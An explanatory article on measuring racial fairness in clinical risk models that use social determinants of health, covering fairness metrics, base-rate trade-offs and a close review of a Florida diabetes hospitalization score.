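# Racial fairness of clinical risk models that use social determinants of health

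## Risk models, racial groups and social variables

A clinical risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's probability of a future health event, such as hospital admission within a year or death within 30 days. Hospitals and insurers use these estimates to decide which patients get extra attention, such as a nurse's phone call, an earlier appointment or a place in a care programme. A model can be accurate on average and still miss a larger share of the sick patients in one racial group than in another. Some researchers now add social information to the models, such as housing stability or neighbourhood crime, partly in the hope of making these errors more equal across groups.

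### From patient records to a flagged patient

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023) followed the usual steps for building a risk model in *Developing A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score (iPsRS)*. They used the electronic health records of 10,192 adults with type 2 diabetes in the University of Florida's health system. Their model predicted whether a patient would be admitted to hospital in the year after their first recorded diabetes diagnosis, using features (input variables) from the three years before it. Most risk models rely on clinical features (diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs) plus age, sex and sometimes race, but this one mainly used social features.

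The team turned each category, such as "unemployed", into a column of zeros and ones so the model could use it, and rescaled each continuous measure to run from 0 to 1. They replaced missing categories with "unknown" and missing numbers with the average.

Then comes fitting, a search for the weights that bring the model's estimates closest to what happened to past patients. In logistic regression, the workhorse of the field, the estimate is

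risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where each x is one of the patient's features and each b is its weight. To take invented numbers, suppose a patient's weighted sum comes to −2.2. The formula gives a risk of about 10%. If the patient also has unstable housing, and that feature has a weight of 0.7, the sum rises to −1.5 and the risk to about 18%. Huang and colleagues fitted several linear models of this general sort, and also XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees and so allows one feature to matter more when another is present. They used patients with diagnoses from 2015 to 2020 for the fitting and kept those with diagnoses in 2021 for a test.

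The model gives each patient a score. Huang and colleagues ranked patients by score and divided them into 11 risk groups. Of the patients in the top 5%, 28.1% were hospitalized within the year, compared with 2.2% of those in the bottom 10%.

A risk score has no effect until someone acts on it. Hospitals commonly act on a score by setting a threshold and flagging patients whose predicted risk is above it as high risk. The threshold depends on staff and money as much as on statistics, since a clinic with two nurses can't phone three thousand patients.

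Researchers usually summarize a model's accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For example, if a model gave risks of 0.30 and 0.12 to two patients who were later admitted to hospital, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to three who were not, there are six pairs of one admitted and one non-admitted patient. The model ranks the admitted patient higher in every pair except 0.12 and 0.20, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

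With a threshold of 0.25, the hospital flags one patient who needed help and misses the other patient who did. With a threshold of 0.11, it catches both but also uses a nurse's time on someone who would have been fine. If the patient with a risk of 0.12 is Black and the other four are White, the AUROC is still 0.83, but the only patient the hospital misses at the higher threshold is Black. Researchers who care about racial fairness therefore also compute error rates separately for each group, using several measures that don't always agree.

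### Race and ethnicity in US records

Calculating error rates for each group requires group labels, which in US health data mostly follow a federal standard. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set the first version in 1977 to help agencies enforce civil rights law. According to the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), from 1997 the standard had one question on whether a person is Hispanic or Latino and another on race, with at least five options: White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander. People could pick more than one race.

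OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) merged the separate race and ethnicity questions into one, with seven minimum categories. Hispanic or Latino is now listed alongside the racial categories, and Middle Eastern or North African is a new category. Adoption has been slow, so the older categories will remain in the data for years. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for the main federal agencies to submit their plans from September 2025 to March 2026, and OMB (2026) then moved it to March 2027. A draft Commerce Department rule would drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

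Studies tend to combine the categories further. Huang and colleagues divided their cohort into non-Hispanic White patients (50%), non-Hispanic Black patients (39%), Hispanic patients (6%, roughly 600 people) and everyone else (5%, about 500 people). People in the last group may have little in common. The National Academies advise researchers against grouping people into an "Other" category, though such small numbers make the practice understandable.

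The labels are also wrong fairly often. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites Klinger and colleagues, who compared health records with patients' own answers and found that the records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* reports a survey of 4,333 parents and guardians in three children's health systems. The record had the wrong race for as many as one child in five in one system and as many as one in nine in the other two. If such mistakes are unrelated to a model's errors, they make two groups look more alike than they are, so a study that uses the recorded labels will tend to understate a gap between the groups.

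Researchers treat these categories as social, and so does the government. OMB calls them "socio-political constructs" and disclaims any attempt to define race biologically or genetically. The National Academies explain why. Any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA, and the remaining variation overlaps across racial groups rather than forming clusters that match them. A single category such as "Black" covers people of very different ancestry. Sickle cell trait protects against malaria, and its distribution around the world follows malaria, not race, though Americans think of sickle cell as a Black disease and people usually cite it as evidence that race is biological. The list of races in the US census has also changed nearly every decade since 1790, and early in the twentieth century Americans commonly counted Italians, Irish people and Jews as separate races.

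Race still matters a great deal to health because it shapes where people live, what work they get and how others treat them. According to the National Academies, race can therefore correlate with an illness without causing it. *Bias in medical AI* applies the same reasoning to algorithms, arguing that a racial difference in clinical data may only be a proxy for socioeconomic or cultural deprivation.

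### Social variables and where they come from

These conditions are called social determinants of health (SDOH). WHO's *Social determinants of health* (2025) defines them as the circumstances of people's lives from birth to old age, including their work and housing, and the larger forces, such as economic policy, that shape those circumstances. In the US, HHS's *Social Determinants of Health Workgroup* divides them into five domains: economic stability, education, health care, neighbourhood and built environment, and social and community context. For modelling, it matters whether a variable describes a person or a place. An individual-level variable is a social fact recorded about one patient, such as unstable housing, while a contextual variable is a social measure of the area where the patient lives, such as its crime rate or median income.

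Individual-level variables are the harder of the two to get. The most direct method is to ask patients, and two widely used questionnaires are PRAPARE, which covers patients' assets as well as their risks, and the Accountable Health Communities tool. Hospitals can also add similar questions to their own record software. But busy staff skip the questions, some patients never open the online portal, and others don't want to tell a clinic that they can't pay the rent. Huang and colleagues cite a national network of community health centres that had screened only 2% of its patients.

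Billing data are another source of social variables. Since 2015 US coders have been able to add Z codes to a patient's record. Codes Z55 to Z65 cover problems with housing, employment, education and similar matters, but coders rarely use them. *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts, 2025) covers 7.07 million people on Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans, who had a hospital stay in 2022. Only 2.1% had such a code. The rate was about 19% for mental health and disability admissions and under 1% for surgical ones, so one can infer very little about how a patient lives from the absence of a code.

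The remaining source is the free text that doctors, nurses and social workers write. Software can search these notes for statements such as "lives in a shelter" and turn them into variables. Huang and colleagues used this method to get variables for education, employment, financial constraints, housing, food security, marital status, smoking, alcohol and drug use. It recovers far more than billing codes. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, a rule-based program found social information in 225 of 226 annotated samples, while billing codes for the matching social categories appeared in at most 14 visits.

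Identifying what a note records is much easier than identifying what the patient would report, however. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, ran a text-extraction system from the University of Florida on the notes of 414 patients there and compared the results with a confidential survey of the same people. In the survey, 22 patients reported unstable housing and 53 reported a lack of transport. The system found none of them. It found 16% of those with money problems and did best on alcohol, at 55%. Some of the misses were software errors and others occurred because nobody wrote the problem down, but the study can't separate the two. The survey is also an imperfect benchmark, since only 3 of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing in it had also reported it on the hospital's own questionnaire.

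Contextual variables avoid most of this trouble because they require only an address. The researcher matches the address to a geographic unit, looks up that unit in a public dataset and copies its values into the patient's record. The unit can be a ZIP code (a postal area), a census tract (a statistical area of roughly 4,000 people) or a county, which in some places has millions of residents. Huang and colleagues used nine-digit ZIP codes, which cover much smaller areas than five-digit ones, to link patients to 114 measures of factors such as food access, walkability, vacant land and crime. They averaged these measures over the places where each patient had lived.

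Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, describe a coarser linkage for MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital. They first mapped each patient's ZIP code to a county. Because ZIP codes can cross county lines, they used a government file that gives the share of each ZIP code's homes in each county, and treated that share as the probability that the patient lived there. They then added the county's social data for the year closest to the admission. Finer data existed, but the team used county-level data to reduce the risk of identifying patients.

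The best-known US area measures are the Area Deprivation Index, the County Health Rankings and the Social Vulnerability Index, which was designed to judge how well communities would cope with natural hazards. Yang and colleagues used the last two, along with the federal Social Determinants of Health Database, which alone supplied 1,327 variables. Each of these variables has the same value for every patient from the same county in the same period, regardless of the patient's own income.

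### What adding them might achieve

An invented example shows the argument for including social variables in a risk model. Suppose unstable housing raises a person's yearly risk of a hospital stay from 10% to 30%, whatever their race, and that 20% of Black patients but only 5% of White patients have unstable housing. The true average risk is then 14% for Black patients and 11% for White patients. A model with no information on housing, fitted to equal numbers of both, predicts 12.5% for everyone, which is too low for Black patients on average and too high for White patients. A model that includes housing predicts 30% or 10% for each person, which is right on average in both groups, and it also ranks patients better by risk. Adding race to this second model would not improve its predictions, because race was related to risk only through housing.

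There is some evidence that real data can behave like this. Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies of prostate cancer, in which Black patients had higher death rates from the disease than White patients in studies that took little account of social factors, but lower rates in studies that took more account of them. However, this finding is about differences in death rates, not errors in a risk model. In the Boston data, Yang and colleagues also found only weak correlations between race and many of the county variables, such as the share of households on food stamps. County averages can therefore capture only a small part of the information associated with race in those records.

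The invented example also assumes that the records capture housing equally well for both groups, that unstable housing carries the same risk in both, and that the groups don't differ in anything else the model lacks. Real data may violate all three assumptions, so only comparisons of models with and without social variables can show whether those variables make a risk model better and fairer across racial groups.

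Adding a housing variable is an attribute-level adjustment, which changes only a model's inputs. Developers can add, drop, replace or repair features, while the outcome, fitting method and threshold stay the same. Huang and colleagues tried a repair called the Disparate Impact Remover. Suppose Black patients tend to live in areas with more recorded crime. The repair gives each patient a new crime value based on their rank within their own racial group, so the middle Black patient and the middle White patient get the same value. Patients keep their order within their group, but the feature no longer indicates which group they belong to. Lowering the threshold for Black patients would be a different kind of remedy, because it changes whom the hospital flags without changing any inputs.

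## How unequal performance is measured

Comparing a model's errors between racial groups starts with counting. Once a hospital has set a threshold, the model either flags a patient or doesn't, and the patient either has the event or doesn't, so there are four possible results. These are the counts for an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom went into hospital within the year:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
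|---|---|---|---|
| Went into hospital | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Stayed out of hospital | 105 (false positives) | 795 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

Most of the common fairness measures divide one number in this table by another for each group, then compare the results across groups. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* that researchers don't use the names of these measures consistently, so it is safer to check a measure's numerator and denominator than to trust its name.

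### The measures and what patients lose

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients who had the event whom the model did not flag:

FNR = false negatives / (false negatives + true positives) = 30/100 = 30%

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients who will need help whom the model fails to flag. If 100 patients are heading for hospital and the model misses 30 of them, those 30 don't get a call and the FNR is 30%. Some papers report sensitivity instead, which is 1 − FNR (here 70%). A model satisfies *equal opportunity* if its FNR is the same in every group. If the FNR is higher for Black patients, a Black patient who will need help is less likely to get it than a White patient who will need it.

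The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients who did not have the event whom the model flagged:

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 105/900 = 11.7%

A false positive may lead to an unnecessary appointment or test for the patient, and it takes up staff time. Chakradeo and colleagues add that many false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore real ones. *Equalized odds* requires both the FNR and the FPR to be the same in every group. A model can fail it by missing patients more often in one group, by raising false alarms more often there, or both, so the failure alone doesn't show how patients were affected.

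The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who did have the event:

PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 70/175 = 40%

*Predictive parity* means that the PPV is the same in every group. If the PPV is lower in one group, more people in that group go through unnecessary follow-up for each person whom follow-up might help. Clinicians may also start to take that group's flags less seriously.

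*Treatment equality* requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives, here 30/105 or 0.29, to be the same in every group. A higher ratio means that a larger share of a group's errors are missed patients rather than unnecessary phone calls. But a group of the same size with 60 missed patients and 210 unnecessary phone calls would also have a ratio of 0.29, despite having twice as many errors.

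Calibration uses the predicted risks themselves and needs no threshold. A model has calibration within groups if

P(event | predicted risk = s, group) = s

for every group and every value of s. Of 100 Black patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event, and the same should hold for 100 White patients. Some authors use a weaker definition, in which a given score only has to correspond to the same event rate in each group, whatever that rate is. Chakradeo and colleagues give an example of poor calibration from the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes. It overestimated the risk of non-Hispanic White people and underestimated that of non-Hispanic Black people. A person whose risk the model underestimates can stay below the threshold while a less endangered person from another group goes above it.

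In their Florida study of diabetes patients, Huang and colleagues calculated seven measures: equal opportunity, equal FPR, equalized odds, predictive parity, treatment equality, equal overall accuracy, and one that requires both equal PPV and an equal share of correct results among unflagged patients. Accuracy is probably the least useful, because a model that flagged nobody would classify 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while the model in the table classifies only 865 correctly.

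### Why hospitalization studies look at missed patients first

Huang and colleagues put most weight on the false negative rate (FNR) because hospitalization is a bad outcome and their score was meant to find people early enough to help them. If the help is a phone call, calling someone who would have been fine does little harm, while failing to call someone who ends up in hospital does much more. False positives can be more harmful in other settings, such as when a criminal court uses a risk score to decide whom to detain. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, clinical researchers most often define fairness as either equal opportunity or equalized odds, and choosing between such measures is a policy decision.

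Studies often compare groups using one number, the FNR ratio, which is a minority group's false negative rate (FNR) divided by that of White patients. If a model misses 45% of the Black patients who are hospitalized and 30% of the White patients who are, the ratio is 1.5.

Huang and colleagues counted a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as fair. This range is a convention. They acknowledge that no cut-off is universally accepted, and the paper they cite for their range, Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, does not contain it. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on which group is the numerator. The lower limit matches the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, a rule of thumb for comparing the rates at which employers select people from different groups. That rule applies to selection rather than errors, and it isn't the law's actual test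 of discrimination, as Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) note in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*.

*Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, a study that used movement sensors to screen older adults, sets a different limit, a tolerance of 0.10 on the difference between error rates. This rule and the ratio band can disagree. FNRs of 10% and 15% fall outside the band, with a ratio of 1.5, but pass the tolerance because they differ by only 5 percentage points. FNRs of 60% and 72% fall within the band, with a ratio of 1.2, but fail the tolerance because they differ by 12 points. A ratio of 1.24 is not meaningfully fairer than one of 1.26, and it helps to see the two rates behind any ratio.

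### Unequal base rates

Two groups can also differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the event, and this limits which measures can be equal at the same time. A well-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score had the same PPV for both groups. Chouldechova analyzed 6,150 defendants from the same data and showed that both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, a score with equal PPVs could not also have had equal error rates.

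The proof takes a few lines. Take a group of N patients with a base rate of p.

1. The number of patients who have the event is pN. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. PPV is the share of flagged patients who are true positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. That makes pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
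3. The number of patients who do not have the event is (1 − p)N. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the FPR, and N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their FPRs must differ.

The group in the table had a base rate of 10%, a PPV of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.3. Suppose a second group of 1,000 patients has the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 20%. Of the 200 patients who go into hospital, the model flags 140. With a PPV of 0.4, it must flag 350 people altogether, so 210 are false positives. The FPR is 210 out of the 800 patients who stayed out of hospital, or 26.3%, compared with 11.7% in the first group.

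| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| FNR | 30% | 30% |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |
| False positives / patients without the event | 105/900 | 210/800 |
| FPR | 11.7% | 26.3% |

A developer can shift this inequality from one metric to another but can't remove it. Lowering the second group's FPR to 11.7% while keeping its FNR at 30% raises its PPV to 60%, so a flag indicates a different level of risk in each group. Lowering the FPR by the same amount while keeping the PPV at 40% raises the group's FNR to 69%. Chouldechova found that equalizing the FPR at a fixed PPV in the Broward County data would have raised the FNR of Black defendants to around 70%. She thought that letting the PPVs differ might be the best option, at least in some cases.

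A model that makes no errors is an exception, because its error rates are equal in every group, but no one has such a model for hospital admissions. A similar limit applies to calibration. Chouldechova cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that, when base rates differ and a score is calibrated, the two groups can't have the same average score both among patients who have the event and among patients who don't.

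Different base rates do not by themselves justify a gap in the false negative rate (FNR), since the two groups above have different base rates but the same FNR. A hospital that cares most about missed patients can aim for equal FNRs and accept unequal false alarms, provided it is open about the choice.

### How risk is spread within a group

Error rates can differ even when base rates don't. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain why in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They begin with the reason for using a risk threshold. Suppose a support programme costs $200 per patient and does $1,000 worth of good for a patient who would otherwise go into hospital. It is then worth offering to anyone whose risk of hospitalisation is above 200/1,000, or 20%. That calculation doesn't involve race, so if the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, the threshold should be too.

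In an invented example, a model predicts each patient's risk exactly in two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, 500 patients have a risk of 5% and 500 have a risk of 25%. In group B, 800 have a risk of 10% and 200 have a risk of 35%. Each group has 150 hospital stays, a base rate of 15%. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags the 500 higher-risk patients in group A, who account for 125 of the 150 stays, so the FNR is 17%. In group B it flags 200 patients, who account for 70 of the 150 stays, so the FNR is 53%. The FNR ratio is 3.2, far outside the band, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and uses the same threshold for every patient.

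Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. A fair decision depends on how the hospital treats people near the threshold, while an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. They also show this with real data, using a model of violent reoffending fitted to the Broward County records. The model had about the same AUROC for Black defendants (0.76) and White defendants (0.75), but a much higher FPR for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the scores of Black defendants worse by blending high-risk and low-risk people together. The FPRs became equal only once the AUROC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

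An error rate can also change while existing patients get the same decisions as before. If a health system enrols a few thousand healthy Black patients and the model flags none of them, the FPR for Black patients falls because the denominator grows.

These are strong objections to defining fairness as equal error rates. The counterargument is that the flag determines who gets help. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, restrict fairness concerns to what they call polar decisions, where nearly everyone would prefer one of the two results. Allocating scarce help among patients who could all benefit from it is one such decision. The 80 people the model missed in group B go without help however well calibrated it is. If group B is a racial minority, the programme reaches fewer than half of the minority patients who needed it and over 80% of the majority patients who did.

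Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may be wrong when costs differ between people or when there isn't enough money to help everyone above the threshold, a shortage that is normal in hospitals. Their argument also requires accurate risk estimates, and calibrated estimates can still be inaccurate. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants by ZIP code alone. If Black and White residents of the same ZIP code default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the bank turns away reliable Black borrowers because of where they live.

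A health model with poor information on some patients could cause the same kind of harm by accident. When features carry little information, predicted risks bunch around the group's average. The 800 people in group B with a risk of 10% might be a mix of people at 2% and people at 40% whom better records would tell apart. In that case, the high FNR reflects a real failure, and collecting better data would help. The error rates alone can't show whether this happened.

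*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by a team from Google and several universities, examines the practice of calculating a model's performance separately for each group. The team found that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities between groups. If the data leave out some kinds of patients, the comparison may be invalid unless researchers state how patients were selected. The team recommends that developers state their assumptions about what causes what, and that they supplement the raw comparison with weighted estimates, which can adjust for differences between the groups in, say, age or illness.

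### When the ratio misleads

The FNR ratio can be close to 1 even when the model misses almost everyone. If a model misses 98% of White patients and 99% of Black patients, the ratio is 1.01. The model in a 2026 Florida study similarly missed nearly every patient. Once the White FNR reaches 80%, the ratio can't go above 1.25 even if the model misses every Black patient, so the band can't detect a disadvantage to Black patients. Comparing the shares of patients the model found is more informative here. In the example above, it found 2 in 100 White patients and 1 in 100 Black patients.

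Small groups pose a different problem, because the denominator of the FNR is the number of patients who had the event, which may be tiny even in a large dataset. Huang and colleagues, for example, had only around 600 Hispanic patients, and fewer still in their final test. If the test included 200 of them and one in ten was hospitalized, the FNR for Hispanic patients would depend on 20 people. It would be 40% if the model missed 8 of them and 50% if it missed 10. With a White FNR of 40%, those two patients would move the Hispanic-to-White ratio from 1.0 to 1.25.

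A confidence interval would show this uncertainty, but Matos and colleagues found that fairness measures are rarely reported with one. For 8 misses out of 20, a standard 95% interval for the FNR is about 22% to 61%. Even if the White FNR were known to be exactly 40%, the ratio of the Hispanic FNR to the White FNR could plausibly be from 0.55 to 1.53. Although a reported ratio of 1.0 suggests equal performance, the study could not show whether the model was fair, biased against Hispanic patients or biased in their favour.

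*A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* illustrates how uncertain sensitivity estimates can be for a small group, though the group is defined by age rather than race. Sensitivity was 0.867 for White patients (interval 0.861 to 0.874) and 0.678 for patients aged 18 to 44 (interval 0.571 to 0.816). The model probably misses more of the younger patients, but the share it misses could be anywhere from 18% to 43%.

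### Judging a model by its consequences

Equal error rates can also come about in a way that helps nobody. Take the model that misses 45% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. The hospital could get a perfect ratio of 1.0 by ignoring some of the White patients it now flags, until it misses 45% of them too. This is known as levelling down, and Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) discuss it in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. They propose comparing how much good a model does in each group. Matos and colleagues give the formula for net benefit as

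net benefit = (1 − FNR) × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

where w is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means that four false alarms cancel out one patient correctly found. Per 1,000 patients, the group with a 10% base rate in the earlier example gets 70 − 105 × 0.25, or about 44, and the group with a 20% base rate gets 140 − 210 × 0.25, or about 88. The model does twice as much good in the second group, mostly because more people there need help. Levelling down shows up at once in this measure, as a loss for White patients and no gain for Black patients.

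Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used data on 477,558 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. Asian and Black participants got more net benefit from a model that included ethnicity than from one that left it out.

Net benefit still gives each error a fixed weight. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) goes further by considering the outcome of each decision. It examines UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child under two might have a urinary tract infection. Getting a urine sample promptly from a child this young requires a catheter, which is unpleasant, so the calculator recommends one only if the risk is at least 2%. The 2018 version used race (Black or not) as a feature. The 2022 version replaced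 it with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever.

By the usual measure, this made the calculator much fairer. The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 0.438 to 0.141. The team then built a decision tree with two decisions (whether to use a catheter and whether to give antibiotics) and the chance events around them, such as a positive urine test or an infection that resists the drug. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with a utility, a number for how good that outcome is. The expected utility of a decision is

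EU = Σ P(outcome | decision) × U(outcome)

and the fairness measure is the difference in average expected utility between the two groups. This barely moved. It was −0.0151 with the old version and −0.0068 with the new one, and the team did not find the change statistically significant (p = 0.44). Yet many individual decisions had changed. Among 112 Black children, the new version recommended a catheter for 27 who would not have had one before and withdrew the recommendation for 7. Among 180 other children, it added 8 and withdrew 35.

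UTICalc is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that a model can become fairer in its predictions without becoming fairer in its results, though that is surely possible. The utilities include only money. A missed infection costs $900 for a second emergency visit and about $4 for antibiotics, while the child's pain and any lasting harm from late treatment are left out. With a heavier penalty for missed infections, the new version might have been clearly better. The negative numbers also mean that Black children had slightly *higher* expected utility than other children under both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for revising the calculator. The change of 0.0083 is about three times its reported standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally give a p-value much smaller than the reported 0.44. Counting consequences is a good idea, but someone has to decide what each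 one is worth, and the result can depend on that decision.

### Recent guidance

The most thorough recent guidance is the review by Matos and colleagues. They found and rated 63 fairness measures in 42 papers. Only 19 of the measures had been designed for health care. They advise against equalized odds because it combines two error rates and is hard to interpret, and against treatment equality because its rationale is unclear. They accept equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates with caution, if a study reports both and has a good reason for its threshold. They recommend comparing AUROCs alongside a measure of calibration, and comparing net benefit by group if the clinical purpose is clear. They would also rather every group reach a minimum acceptable level of performance than have studies pursue equality regardless of the consequences.

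All of these measures, except comparisons of how many people the model flags, treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Matos and colleagues warn against this where the record may reflect unequal care. They cite a US model that predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because Black patients had received less care, their costs were lower, and the model underestimated how ill they were. Comparing the share of patients flagged in each group might have exposed the problem sooner.

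*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes another limitation of AUROC. Calculating it separately for each group tests only whether the model ranks patients correctly against others in the same group. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.40 and 0.20 to two White patients and 0.15 and 0.05 to two Black patients, and only the first patient in each pair is hospitalised. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0 in both groups, but the Black patient who was hospitalised ranks below the White patient who wasn't. If a hospital gave two programme places to the patients with the highest predicted risks, both would go to White patients.

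TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, expects developers to address fairness. Chakradeo and colleagues note that researchers have followed such guidelines very poorly, and they advise clinicians to check whether a study explicitly justifies its choice of fairness measure. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* gives developers a more specific list: calibration in each group, differences in false negative rate, net benefit at the chosen threshold, and the clinical consequences of the errors. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review of 20 studies, fewer than a quarter of which reported any fairness measure.

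## A diabetes score built from social variables

Huang and colleagues called their diabetes model a polysocial risk score because it combines many social circumstances into one number, as a polygenic score combines many genes. They fitted it with three different sets of social variables and compared the errors by race each time, which shows how the choice of variables affected each group. They posted a first preprint in September 2023. In December they posted a revised version, *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), with the same accuracy figures and error ratios. *Nature Communications* published the article in 2024.

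### Patients and variables

UF Health has more than a million patients and runs hospitals in Gainesville and Jacksonville. To enter the study, an adult needed a diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes, at least one prescription for a glucose-lowering drug, and at least one visit in the three years before the first recorded diagnosis and another in the year after it. More than 94% of people with both the code and the prescription have the disease.

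Requiring a visit in the following year is a bigger problem, because a clinic that calculates a score on the day of diagnosis can't know who will come back. The rule also excludes everyone who stayed away all year. Some of them were well, but others may have lacked transport or insurance, or gone to a hospital outside the system, and a social risk score ought to identify these people.

Black patients were younger than White patients on average (56 against 60). They were also more likely to have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes (about 20% against 11%), and to be unemployed (19% against 11%). The cohort table lists 4,011 Black and 5,133 White patients but only 495 Hispanic patients, or 4.9% of the total, although the text of the preprint gives 6%. The text also gives Medicaid shares of 41% for Black patients and 28% for White patients. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) had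 reported the same two figures for a different cohort of 28,874 patients in *Impact of Contextual-Level Social Determinants of Health on Newer Antidiabetic Drug Adoption*. Someone in the group probably copied the sentence over by mistake, so the table is the safer source.

The individual-level variables came mostly from software that reads clinical notes, plus the insurance type in the patient's record. The 114 contextual variables came from six kinds of source, and Li and colleagues describe the geographic unit each one uses. The food-access measures and the counts of vacant addresses describe census tracts. The walkability index, which runs from 1 to 20, describes a smaller unit called a block group. Crime rates cover a whole county. If the diabetes score used the same crime files, as seems likely, matching patients by nine-digit ZIP code made no difference to those variables.

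The team averaged the finer measures over a circle around each patient's ZIP code. Both preprints give the radius as 250 miles, which is almost certainly a misprint for 250 metres, the radius used in the drug study. A 250-mile circle around Gainesville covers most of Florida and would have given nearly every patient the same neighbourhood.

### Two kinds of model

Huang and colleagues fitted each set of variables (individual-level, contextual, and both together) with several linear models and with XGBoost. The best of the linear models was ridge regression, which is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It looks for the weights that minimize

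prediction error + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

where λ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty helps when many features nearly duplicate each other, as neighbourhood measures do. Without it, the fitting can give one crime rate a huge positive weight and a similar crime rate a huge negative one, which works on past patients and fails on new ones. With it, the two share a modest weight between them.

Ridge regression gives each feature the same weight for every patient, while XGBoost can let distance from a supermarket, for example, matter more for people without a car.

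Most patients were not hospitalized, so the team rebalanced the training data before fitting the model. They tried duplicating hospitalized patients, dropping some of the non-hospitalized patients, and dropping non-hospitalized patients so that the two groups matched on the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a weighted count of serious illnesses. Of the patients diagnosed before 2021, they used 70% to fit the model, 10% to decide when to stop training, and 20% as an internal test set.

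### How well the score ranked patients

With individual-level variables alone, the best models had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71. Contextual variables alone gave 0.60 to 0.62, and both together gave 0.72. The 114 contextual variables, which described the places where patients lived, were somewhat better than chance on their own and added 0.01 or 0.02 to the AUROC from the dozen or so individual-level variables.

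An AUROC of 0.72 is respectable for a model without diagnoses or laboratory results, but its variables are not purely social. In the September preprint, Medicare coverage and smoking both raised the predicted risk. Medicare coverage depends largely on age, so the insurance variable partly measures age.

The team ranked the variables with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features according to how far each one moved it. Housing stability ranked first in both XGBoost and ridge regression. This is weak evidence that unstable housing puts people in hospital, because only 80 of the 10,192 patients had a record of being homeless or in a shelter, and more than half had unknown housing status. When Huang and colleagues refitted the model with its top 15 features, unknown housing status had the largest effect of any value, and it lowered the predicted risk. The model was probably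 using the variable mainly to distinguish patients whose notes mentioned housing from patients whose notes didn't. Clinicians write more about people they see more often, and those people tend to be sicker.

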